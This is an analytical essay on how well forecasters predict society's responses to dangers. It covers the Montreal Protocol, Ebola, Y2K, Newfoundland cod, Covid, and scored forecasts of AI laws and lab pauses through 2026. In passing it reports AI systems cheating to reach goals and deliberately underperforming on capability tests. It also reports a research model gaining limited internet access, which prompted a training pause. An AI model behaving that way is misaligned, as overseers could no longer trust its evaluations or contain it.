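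The Montreal Protocol required a freeze by 1990 and a cut to half of 1986 levels by 1999, with regular scientific reviews. Governments later tightened it until they had phased out about 98% of the chemicals it covers.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world without regulation, in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year. That world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The scientists who advised the negotiators had assumed the same growth but expected a loss of about 10%. Governments acted even though this estimate of the damage without regulation was much too low.

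But the 67% is a poor estimate of what would have happened if the Montreal talks had failed. In the simulation, production grows 3% a year whatever the damage, reaching about ten times its 1987 level by 2065. People who had lost a sixth of their ozone by 2020 would surely have done something about it. Assuming inaction is the right way to measure the effect of society's whole response, but it exaggerates the effect of one treaty.

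Accounts of the Montreal Protocol differ on how much visible damage mattered. An essay on warning shots in the newsletter The Option Space gives much of the credit for the agreement to the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which made the threat urgent for politicians and the public. Albritton says the negotiators left the hole out of their official case because scientists still disagreed about its cause. Measurements of worldwide ozone were also disputed. He calls Montreal a case of global action before anyone had unambiguously observed the effects. Both accounts may be true, since the hole could have influenced voters without being part of the official case. But if Albritton is right about what persuaded the negotiators, a forecast can sometimes be enough to bring about an agreement.

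The ozone layer has not fully recovered. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, reported that unusual weather had produced the seventh-largest ozone hole in 48 years of monitoring. The agency still expects the layer to recover later this century, and its scientists estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 levels. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) covers research suggesting that space debris and emissions from chemical manufacturing could delay recovery by up to a decade.

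### Ebola and the millennium bug

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015. Its model gave 550,000 reported cases, which the CDC multiplied by about 2.5 to account for unreported cases. The projection assumed no further intervention and no change in people's behavior. The CDC also estimated that the epidemic would be nearly over by the same date if about 70% of patients received care in places where they were unlikely to infect others.

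The two countries reported about 25,000 cases over the whole epidemic. Multiplying by 2.5 again gives about 62,000, less than a twentieth of the projection. Foreign governments sent money, staff and troops, but this aid can't account for the entire difference. Liberians had already begun to change how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and cases there were falling before most of the foreign-built clinics opened. American troops built 11 treatment centres in Liberia, and nine of them never treated an Ebola patient.

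The CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases assumed both that governments would do nothing more and that ordinary people would carry on as before while their neighbours died. The second assumption is easy to miss in the phrase "without further intervention". Some of the gap between the projection and the actual number of cases may also come from the model, since epidemics rarely keep doubling at the same rate for months.

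Y2K, the millennium bug, is harder to classify. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The economist Edward Yardeni eventually put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%, because he expected repairs to finish too late. His was an all-things-considered estimate that assumed a weak response. American businesses and government agencies spent roughly $100 billion on the problem. Some faults occurred, including one that gave more than 150 pregnant women in England wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but no recession followed.

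Sceptics point to countries such as Italy, which spent little and also had few problems, as evidence that much of the danger was never real. The argument is good but incomplete, because those countries often ran the same commercial software, which its makers had already fixed for customers elsewhere. The countries also had time to repair whatever broke. Most likely, programmers prevented many costly failures, but a global recession was never close. If so, Yardeni could have both underestimated the repairs and overestimated the danger from the bug.

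### Emissions below the worst pathway

Many of the most severe climate forecasts use a pathway called RCP 8.5, published in 2011. It assumes no new climate policy, a large population, slow technical progress and almost ten times as much coal use by 2100. It was meant to represent the high end of futures without climate policy, but many later studies presented it as business as usual. Actual emissions are now heading well below it.

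Ord gives people's efforts part of the credit. That is fair for solar power, which became cheap partly because governments subsidised it early. But the coal boom in RCP 8.5 may never have been likely, in which case policy did not prevent it. Measuring the success of climate policy by the gap between RCP 8.5 and today's path gives society too much credit, just as crediting it with all 70 quiet outcomes would. The world is also still warming, so part of the disaster that forecasters described is yet to come.

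### When the response failed

Canada took control of the seas up to 200 miles from its coast in 1977. Officials expected the cod off Newfoundland, which foreign fleets had depleted, to recover under scientific quotas. They assumed that the fishery would be managed competently. But government scientists overestimated how many fish were left, partly because modern trawlers could find dense shoals even as the cod population shrank. Inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling, said in the 1980s that something was wrong.

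In 1989 scientists revised their figures and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The government set it at 235,000 to protect jobs. Three years later it closed the fishery for what it expected to be two years, which put some 30,000 people out of work. The commercial fishery reopened only in 2024. Forecasters here relied on action that came too late, which is the reverse of the error that Schubert calls sleepwalk bias.

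Governments had warnings before Covid-19 too. In September 2019 an international panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, described a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and said the world was not ready for one. A month later another group of experts published an index that ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness. More than a million Americans then died of Covid-19. The index measured what the country was equipped to do, but its leaders and public did not do all of it. The nuclear forecasters had also confused ability with intent, but this time the mistake led to too much optimism.

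Ord says he made a similar mistake. Before the pandemic, he wrote that a clear and present danger would move humanity to unite, and he thought highly of the World Health Organization and the CDC. He now believes both fell short of their reputations. One explanation he has heard is that they could have managed such a crisis a generation ago but lost the skill over decades of not needing it. If so, a good record from long ago is weak evidence that a response is likely now.

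Experts thought a COVID-19 vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but scientists had several within one. A forecaster in January 2020 could therefore have been too optimistic about governments and too pessimistic about vaccine development, and a single probability of "an adequate response" would have hidden both errors.

Biosecurity experts expected covid to bring a burst of spending on pandemic defence before people lost interest. They had been planning how to spread the money across many kinds of threat and keep it from being diverted later, but little of it came. In 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion programme, and Congress funded only a small part of it. Ord is also surprised that scientists still make dangerous pathogens more transmissible or deadly, much as they did before, although credible investigations are about evenly split on whether covid escaped from a laboratory.

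### Why remembered cases are a poor sample

The cases above are famous, and famous cases overrepresent failures. Disasters lead to deaths, lawsuits and inquiries, so they are better documented than disasters that somebody quietly prevented, which may leave only a memo. In the example of 100 warnings, people prevented 30 disasters and failed to prevent another 30. If historians remember 90% of the failures and 30% of the successes, they will study 27 failures and 9 successes, and society will seem to succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%.

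Writers who want to show that cooperation works create the opposite bias by repeatedly citing the Montreal Protocol. The essay in The Option Space states that its cases are well-documented events that people who work on AI governance often cite. Studying such cases is a sensible way to learn how treaties come about, but it can't show how often they do.

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, is the nearest thing to a systematic study. It covers 20 possible cases of people acting a decade or more before a threat. One researcher spent about half an hour on each case and scored it out of ten for how closely it resembled early work on AI risk. Antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, because Alexander Fleming warned of it in 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty scored 6.14 and Y2K 5.76. None matched the group's benchmark,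 the physicist Leó Szilárd's early efforts to deal with the danger of nuclear weapons.

Those scores can't be used to estimate how likely society is to respond to a danger. The group found its cases through web searches, friends and a cash reward for good leads, and it was looking for actions, so a danger that everybody ignored was unlikely to be included. It also rated how far-sighted each effort was, not whether it worked.

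AI Impacts has also compiled a list of warning signs that campaigners used to promote policies, with ratings of each event's harm and relevance. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it starts from the warning instead of the response. But the list includes only events that somebody campaigned on, so it omits warnings that nobody took up. *The historical parallels preliminary reflection*, a forum post, calls for a wide collection of warning shots and suggests that regulators hesitate to restrict anything profitable until something bad happens. A researcher who collected only cases with a triggering accident couldn't test that idea, because the data would exclude cases like Montreal, where people acted on a forecast.

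A fair sample would start with warnings from a fixed source and date, made before anybody knew how they would turn out. A researcher might take every serious danger that government science advisers in several countries named in 1970, 1980 and 1990, including the forgotten ones, and record the forecast, the reaction it assumed and the deadline. Two or more judges would then decide separately whether each danger was real, whether people responded and whether the response changed the outcome, and report how often they disagreed. Dangers that have yet to arrive would be counted separately.

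Even this sample would over-represent dangers that advisers notice, but it would be much better than seven famous stories, and it would give forecasters a base rate to start from.

### What went with an effective response

The remembered cases are more useful for working out under what conditions people respond than how often they do. Four conditions recur: the harm is visible, there is time to act, a few people can decide, and a cheap substitute exists for the dangerous thing. The ratings below are rough judgements.

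| Danger | Visible harm | Time to act | Few deciders | Cheap substitute | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Disputed at first | Decades | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Y2K | Only in tests | Years | No | Yes, repair | Strong |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Months | No | Yes, safer care and burial | Strong but late |
| Nuclear spread | Yes | Years | Yes | Partly, US protection | Mostly effective |
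| High emissions | Slow to appear | Decades | No | Increasingly | Partial |
| Newfoundland cod | Hidden until late | Years | Yes | No | Failed |
| Covid-19 | Yes | Weeks | No | Not until vaccines | Mixed |

Having a substitute seems to matter most. Programmers fixed Y2K although thousands of organisations had to act separately, because each could repair its own systems and gained by doing so. The Canadian government could have cut the cod quota on its own, but it had no other work to offer the fishermen. In the ozone case, the chemical company DuPont opposed regulation until it had profitable alternatives to CFCs, then supported it. But with seven hand-picked cases, nobody can separate the effect of a substitute from the effects of other differences between the cases.

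The Option Space adds a condition missing from the table, an institution ready to act as soon as the opportunity comes. When the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the harm stayed within the United States, and no treaty followed. The US nuclear industry set up its own inspection body. In April 1986 the Chernobyl reactor exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had the experts and lawyers, and both sides in the Cold War belonged to it. Nuclear operators also founded a worldwide version of the American inspection body. The 2011 Fukushima disaster received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

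The two conventions that quickly followed Chernobyl oblige countries to report nuclear accidents and help one another deal with them, but they don't make reactors safer. A binding convention on reactor safety took until 1994. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning, much more slowly than the two Chernobyl conventions, but it dealt with the cause of the danger.

### How far AI meets the conditions

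AI's most favorable feature is its small number of decision-makers. A few companies build the most capable systems, so a slowdown would need the agreement of far fewer people than a cut in carbon emissions. But Ord observes that in 2023 a race between research labs became a race between some of the largest companies on Earth. The labs also came to depend on those companies for computing power, and the companies want products quickly. CFC makers competed too, but they did not fear that a new product would let a rival dominate the world.

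The harm from AI is only partly visible. AI systems have cheated to reach their goals and deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities, but according to The Option Space such incidents had not led to any international action. ChatGPT's release in 2022 drew enormous attention and helped lead to new government safety institutes, yet the British summit that followed produced only a non-binding declaration. People might also disagree about the cause of an AI disaster. Radiation over Sweden pointed to a reactor, but investigators of an epidemic might never agree on how much a chatbot had helped the person who started it.

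AI Impacts found that AI differed most from its historical cases in how much chance people had to learn from mistakes. Some of those cases had seemed to offer no such chance but did. The planners who prepared for Hurricane Katrina, for example, had earlier hurricanes to learn from. AI may likewise produce plenty of small failures to study before any large one, or it may be a real exception, in which the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again. The survey can't show which is right, and people who disagree about it should give very different response probabilities.

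The relevant precedent depends on how much time people have between recognising the danger and catastrophe, and that is uncertain. If they have twenty years, the Montreal Protocol is a reasonable model. If they have two, that process is far too slow, and the best precedent is the response to Chernobyl, which depended on an existing institution, the IAEA. AI has no equivalent with members on both sides of the main rivalry, so a forecaster who expects little warning should give a low probability to a strong treaty and a higher one to a quick, limited measure, such as a duty to report accidents.

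AI compares worst with earlier dangers on substitutes, because nothing else offers what companies and governments hope to get from the most powerful systems. Ord has suggested that governments could ban advanced AI *agents*, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, while people continue to benefit from systems that only answer questions. This would resemble the switch away from CFCs if the safer product were nearly as useful. But companies are already selling agents because customers want work done as well as questions answered, so switching to the substitute would mean giving up some of what customers want.

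Technical safeguards for AI have better precedents than a lasting halt to the most profitable systems. A safeguard that also makes a product more reliable resembles a Y2K repair, because each company gains by adopting it whatever its rivals do. A forecaster could have some confidence that companies would adopt such safeguards. A lasting halt looks more like the decision Canada faced in 1989, when the government knew its cod stock was in trouble and still set the quota at nearly twice what its scientists advised.

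## How well AI regulation has been forecast

Since 2021, people on public forecasting sites have given probabilities for particular AI laws, vetoes and pauses. Many of those questions closed between 2023 and 2025, so there is now a short record of forecasts to compare with what happened.

Volunteers enter probabilities on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, and each site pools them. People bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. If a ticket that pays $1 when a bill passes costs 30 cents, traders as a group give the bill about a 30% chance of passing.

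The simplest score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

### The EU AI Act and Biden's executive order

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a broad law on AI, in April 2021. That December, Schoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, asked Metaculus forecasters for a date. Their final answer was 30 May 2024, nine days after EU governments gave the law its last approval. The European Parliament had already voted for the final text that March, so by the end forecasters were mostly predicting when the remaining official steps would happen. Their final answer is not evidence of how well they had forecast the law in 2021.

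Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023) asked in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* whether the law would cover the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The final forecast was 99%, and the law did cover them. A forecast from November 2023 would be a better test, because France, Germany and Italy were then opposing binding rules for these models, and negotiators didn't settle the matter until December.

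Two forecasting questions about the EU AI Act had fixed deadlines. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) opened less than two weeks before its deadline of 16 June. The 33 forecasters gave a 62% chance, and Parliament voted in time. Metaculus gave the pooled forecast a baseline score of 36.6, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and complete certainty in the correct outcome earns 100. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), 40 forecasters gave a final probability of 16% that the EU would publish the Act before 25 May 2024. The EU published it in July 2024.

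President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) asked whether a president would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028. Forecasters' final probability was 88.5%, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

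Predicting the repeal of Biden's AI safety order was mostly a matter of predicting an election. The Republican Party had promised repeal in July 2024, and three days after the vote Fortune (2024) reported that experts agreed Trump would keep the promise. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond correctly predicted a repeal on the first day, according to Improve the News' *Will Trump rescind Bidens AI safety order*. Before the vote, someone who gave Trump an even chance of winning could hardly have been so confident. A forecaster can understand AI policy well and still misjudge how long a response will last, because it may depend on an election that voters decide for reasons other than AI.

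### California's two bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. Before Governor Gavin Newsom decided whether to sign it, the forum post *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* asked why Manifold traders put a veto at about 50% when the base rate was only about 15%. One reply suggested that Newsom was a prominent target who wanted to be president, so he cared more about national politics than state legislators did.

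In September, while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed a 77% chance of a veto, a 17% chance of a signature and a 6% chance that he would do neither, in which case the bill would also become law. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The traders' 23% chance of the bill becoming law had a squared error of 0.053. A forecast of 85%, based on the base rate alone, would have had a squared error of 0.72.

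After Newsom vetoed the bill, traders in Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* argued about what the veto meant. Newsom had complained that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous and covered harmless uses of large ones. One trader predicted that when the next bill came up, "the people with real power will get the veto they wanted".

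The next bill, SB 53, followed the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the bill as a weaker sequel. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, as his office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).

Traders on Manifold did not anticipate that SB 53 would pass. *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51% in January, 47% in June and still only 52% in mid-September, around the time the legislature passed the bill. Traders may have given too much weight to the veto of SB 1047 in 2024 and overlooked how much less SB 53 demanded. The market was also tiny, with just 17 traders, whereas 519 people traded $554,000 on SB 1047 at Polymarket, according to Struct.

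### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Forecasting this meant predicting whether the federal government would remove one of society's responses to AI.

Forecasters gave the proposed federal bar on state AI regulation very little chance of passing. The crowd forecast was 3% on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) and 0.1% on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). But the Metaculus question opened only on 30 June, the day before the Senate removed the bar by 99 votes to 1, so its forecast is little evidence of foresight.

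The traders' earlier arguments are more informative. One trader in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* thought people betting on Yes had overlooked a Senate rule that keeps unrelated measures out of budget bills. The Senate's rules adviser accepted a rewritten version of the provision, but senators removed it anyway. The trader correctly predicted that the provision would fail but was wrong about why, which can't be seen from a score.

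The rewritten provision tied federal broadband money to states' compliance, which also made it harder to say what would count as a ban. The creator of Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) ruled that a penalty of $500 million per state or less would not count, while $40 billion might.

Trump later issued an executive order against state AI laws, as the State of AI Report had predicted, and created a task force to challenge them in court. Forecasters had been right about Congress, but anyone who read their 3% as the chance of any federal action against state laws would not have expected the order.

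Forecasters correctly expected that Congress would pass no major AI law before 2026. The final forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was 1%. Executive orders and new rules under existing laws did not count. Nor did a 2025 law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, because it regulates content and not AI development.

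### Calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on leading AI development. It gathered more than 25,000 signatures within five weeks, according to a workshop report by Metaculus, but no leading lab paused.

Forecasters did not expect a leading AI lab to pause training. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), they gave a 2.5% chance that one of the three would announce a pause, of any length, of all training runs above some size for safety reasons before 2026. Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause*, stood at 4% in February 2025. No such pause came by the deadline. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 10% chance that at least three leading labs would jointly commit to limiting their AI's capabilities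 before 2026, and Metaculus resolved that question No.

In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, Leibowich and Aldred (2023) asked more narrowly whether any of three companies would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities in it. None of them paused a model for that reason.

On Metaculus, 28 people estimated the chance that a developer would pause training over a dangerous capability. They put it at 3% if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication before 2025, and at 1% if none did. Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself and keep itself running without human help.

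These forecasters expected a frightening test result to triple the chance that developers would pause, but only to 3%. Schubert would call that a forecast of sleepwalking. Nobody can score the 3% forecast, because no model passed the test in time and Metaculus cancelled the half of the question that depended on a model passing.

### Which way the errors leaned

Forecasts are easier to check for bias if every question is phrased so that Yes means more action against AI risk. For example, the 88.5% chance that Biden's order would be revoked or amended becomes an 11.5% chance that it would survive intact.

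| Action | Forecast from | Probability | Happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament adopts its position by mid-June 2023 | June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.144 |
| AI Act covers foundation models | Final, 2024 | 99% | Yes | 0.000 |
| AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | Final, 2024 | 16% | No | 0.026 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | September 2024 | 23% | No | 0.053 |
| Biden's order survives to November 2028 | Final, by January 2025 | 11.5% | No | 0.013 |
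| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | September 2025 | 52% | Yes | 0.230 |
| Federal AI law before 2026 | Final, 2025 | 1% | No | 0.000 |
| Leading lab pauses large training runs before 2026 | February 2025 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Three labs jointly limit capabilities before 2026 | 2024 or 2025 | 10% | No | 0.010 |

The forecasts' average squared error is 0.053, far better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but much of that advantage comes from easy questions and late forecasts. The two largest errors, on the European Parliament and on California in 2025, make up nearly four-fifths of the total. In both cases, forecasters expected less action than occurred.

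Counting only the large errors would be misleading, though, because six of the nine errors were slight overestimates, such as giving a 10% chance to an action that didn't happen. To account for both kinds of error, we can add up the nine probabilities. They sum to 2.8, so forecasters should have expected about three of the actions to happen, and three did.

The close match is weak evidence that forecasters were unbiased. If the nine outcomes were independent and every probability was right, anything from one to four actions would have been unsurprising. If forecasters were seriously biased and the true probability of each action was twice their estimate, the expected number would be 3.6, which also fits a result of three. Nine questions are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, and the sample is effectively smaller because the same governor decided two of them and the same few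 companies decided two others.

The record also covers only a period when AI had done little visible harm. Forecasters who correctly predicted the reaction to a mild danger could still be wrong about the reaction to a severe one, and severe cases matter most for an estimate of catastrophe.

### What the expert panel expected in 2026

The ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, when the danger from AI was easier to see. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034.

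People who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited powers under the EU AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. People who expected a later restriction argued that governments have less need to step in if companies hold back dangerous models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

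The American export-control directive of 12 June fits that last argument well. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, one of the two models the directive covered, on 9 June. The government acted within days, but only after the release, so a forecaster who gave the question a low probability might be right under its rules and still have underestimated the government.

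The panel's other answers suggest that experts expected governments to act before a major disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 and a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, well below the 50% chance of a restricted release by 2030. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, and a smaller incident could also prompt a restriction.

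They also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median answers depended on how far AI had progressed by 2030:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Neither scenario specifies how society responds, so each estimate should include whatever response the expert thought likely in that scenario. The fivefold difference in estimated risk by 2050 therefore combines the effects of more powerful AI and less time to react, so it can't show how much risk a law would remove.

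The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it would play a part in almost any catastrophe. Others thought that dangers other than AI were substantial in their own right.

### What governments and developers did in 2026

In early June 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 10% chance that xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* Under Kalshi's rules, a pause on even a single model would count.

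OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training on 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Either pause appears to count under Kalshi's rules. If so, the 10% forecast underestimated the chance of action, and its squared error of 0.81 is larger than all nine errors in the table combined. Only about $5,000 had been traded in that market, so few people had much reason to correct the price.

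Forecasters who gave a 2.5% or 4% chance of a pause before 2026 were right that none would happen by then, but OpenAI stopped its largest training runs in September 2026, less than nine months after that deadline. Participants in the 2023 workshop had imagined a pause in which terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians and news coverage of the scandal pushes countries toward a halt. The actual cause was a containment failure inside a company, which the public might never have noticed.

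Traders quickly changed their expectations after one pause made another seem possible. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training that month, an idea that had seemed fringe a few months earlier.

More than 1,100 AI company employees also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Irving had said that lab heads would only take steps that others took too, and several of them were now publicly willing to slow down together.

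Washington was much less receptive. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic.

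Some opponents distrust Anthropic. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour. Safety advocates, by contrast, objected that a bill Anthropic had circulated privately was weaker than the main one before Congress.

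In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but Congress had not passed it by early December. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the wider bill that the FRONTIER Act came from. Barnett predicted this kind of reaction, in which a demonstrated capability moves a legislator before it has caused a disaster.

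Other forecasters had expected slow progress. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, McGuire, Duffy and other fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in late 2025 and early 2026 that binding international agreements on AI were unlikely in 2026 and that US regulation would be harder if Chinese companies caught up. They gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be scored, but no major agreement had followed by early December. In May, the Manifold market *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* gave a 26% chance of a new federal safety requirement during the year, by law or executive order.

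So far, people who expected quick legislation in 2026 have been wrong, and so have people who expected companies to carry on as before. A single forecast of society's overall response would have looked reasonable because it averaged these two errors.

### Passing a law and lowering the risk

A forecaster can correctly predict that a law will pass and still misjudge how much it improves safety. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 state AI bills in 2024, 90 of which had become law. Newsom signed 18 AI bills that year. Judged by the number of laws, California's response was vigorous, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the most powerful models.

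SB 53 does address those models, mainly by requiring developers to disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as filling a void left by Congress. Disclosure lowers the risk only if it changes what someone does, for example if a company is embarrassed into better testing or a regulator notices a gap and acts on it. Manifold traders underestimated the chance that California would pass such a law, but correcting their forecast might hardly change an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

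Suppose a law has an 80% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 50% chance of being enforced well. Good enforcement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 24%, and otherwise the law would have no effect. The law then lowers the overall estimate by 2.4 percentage points (0.8 × 0.5 × 6). Someone who treated the same law as Anna and Boris's serious effort, which cuts the risk to 5%, would lower the estimate by 20 points (0.8 × 25).

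A new law can also replace existing protections. According to King, who supports it, the FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to check whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the Act would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. If state laws had already cut a risk from 30% to 27%, and the federal law that replaced them brought it to 24%, the federal law would have lowered the risk by three percentage points rather than six.

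The 88.5% forecast that Biden's AI executive order would be repealed or amended was accurate, but it doesn't measure how much risk the repeal added. The order had started to build government capacity for testing frontier models, and Frazier (2025) says in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that the repeal reversed this. The added risk depends on what the tests would have found and whether anybody would have acted on the results.

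A forecast about legislation would not cover some of the most important changes in 2026. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September barely delayed AI's progress, but afterward the company ran its frontier training without live internet access and built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

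## Combining estimates that rest on different assumptions

People who collect AI risk estimates usually want a single number, and the easiest way to get one is to average the list. One such list, the chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) According to a note on the chart, conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary between entries. The chart groups people by whether they think outside control of AI would be enough. This grouping helps a little, but someone can think control would work and still doubt that anybody will impose it.

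Averaging estimates that make different assumptions about society's response is like averaging prices when only some include sales tax. Suppose four people hold the same views. They put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if society doesn't respond and 6% if it does, and they think the two cases are equally likely, so their overall estimate is 13%. If two of them report the risk without a response and two report the overall risk, the average is 16.5%. If one reports the risk without a response and three report the risk with one, the average is 9.5%, seven points lower, even though their views are the same. A yearly survey could therefore show the risk falling only because more respondents took regulation into account after seeing news about it.

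### From four numbers to one

The remedy is to label each estimate, convert them all to one kind, pool them, vary the assumptions and report the whole calculation.

Suppose four experts give 30%, 8%, 2% and 15% for the same event by the same date. The plain mean is 13.8%. The questions and the experts' written reasons show that the 30% is a no-response estimate, the 8% is an all-things-considered estimate and the 2% is a given-response estimate, but nothing shows what the fourth expert assumed in giving 15%.

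An insurer would want all four as all-things-considered estimates. Converting them takes a response probability r and a response effect e, which is the share of the risk that remains after a response. By the identity that joins the three estimates,

all-things-considered = no-response × (1 − r + r·e)

With r = 0.5 and e = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.65. The first expert's 30% becomes 19.5%, and the second expert's 8% stays as it is. The third expert's 2% already assumes a response, so dividing it by 0.3 recovers a no-response estimate of 6.7%. Multiplying that by 0.65 gives 4.3%.

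The fourth expert's 15% could be any of the three kinds:

| The 15% read as | Converted figure | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|
| No-response | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| All-things-considered | 15% | 11.7% |
| Given-response | 32.5% | 16.1% |

The best solution is to ask the fourth expert what the 15% assumes about society's response. Dropping it would give a mean of 10.6%, but an analyst who dropped every estimate with unstated assumptions would lose most of the well-known ones. The least likely reading is probably that the expert assumed a successful response, since few people do that without mentioning it. But this is a guess about how people talk, and it changes the combined estimate by several percentage points.

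If the experts have given their own response probabilities, the analyst should use those, because a common figure applies one person's view of politics to every forecast. For example, if the first expert sees only a 10% chance of a response, the 30% converts to 27.9%, not the 19.5% that the common figure gives.

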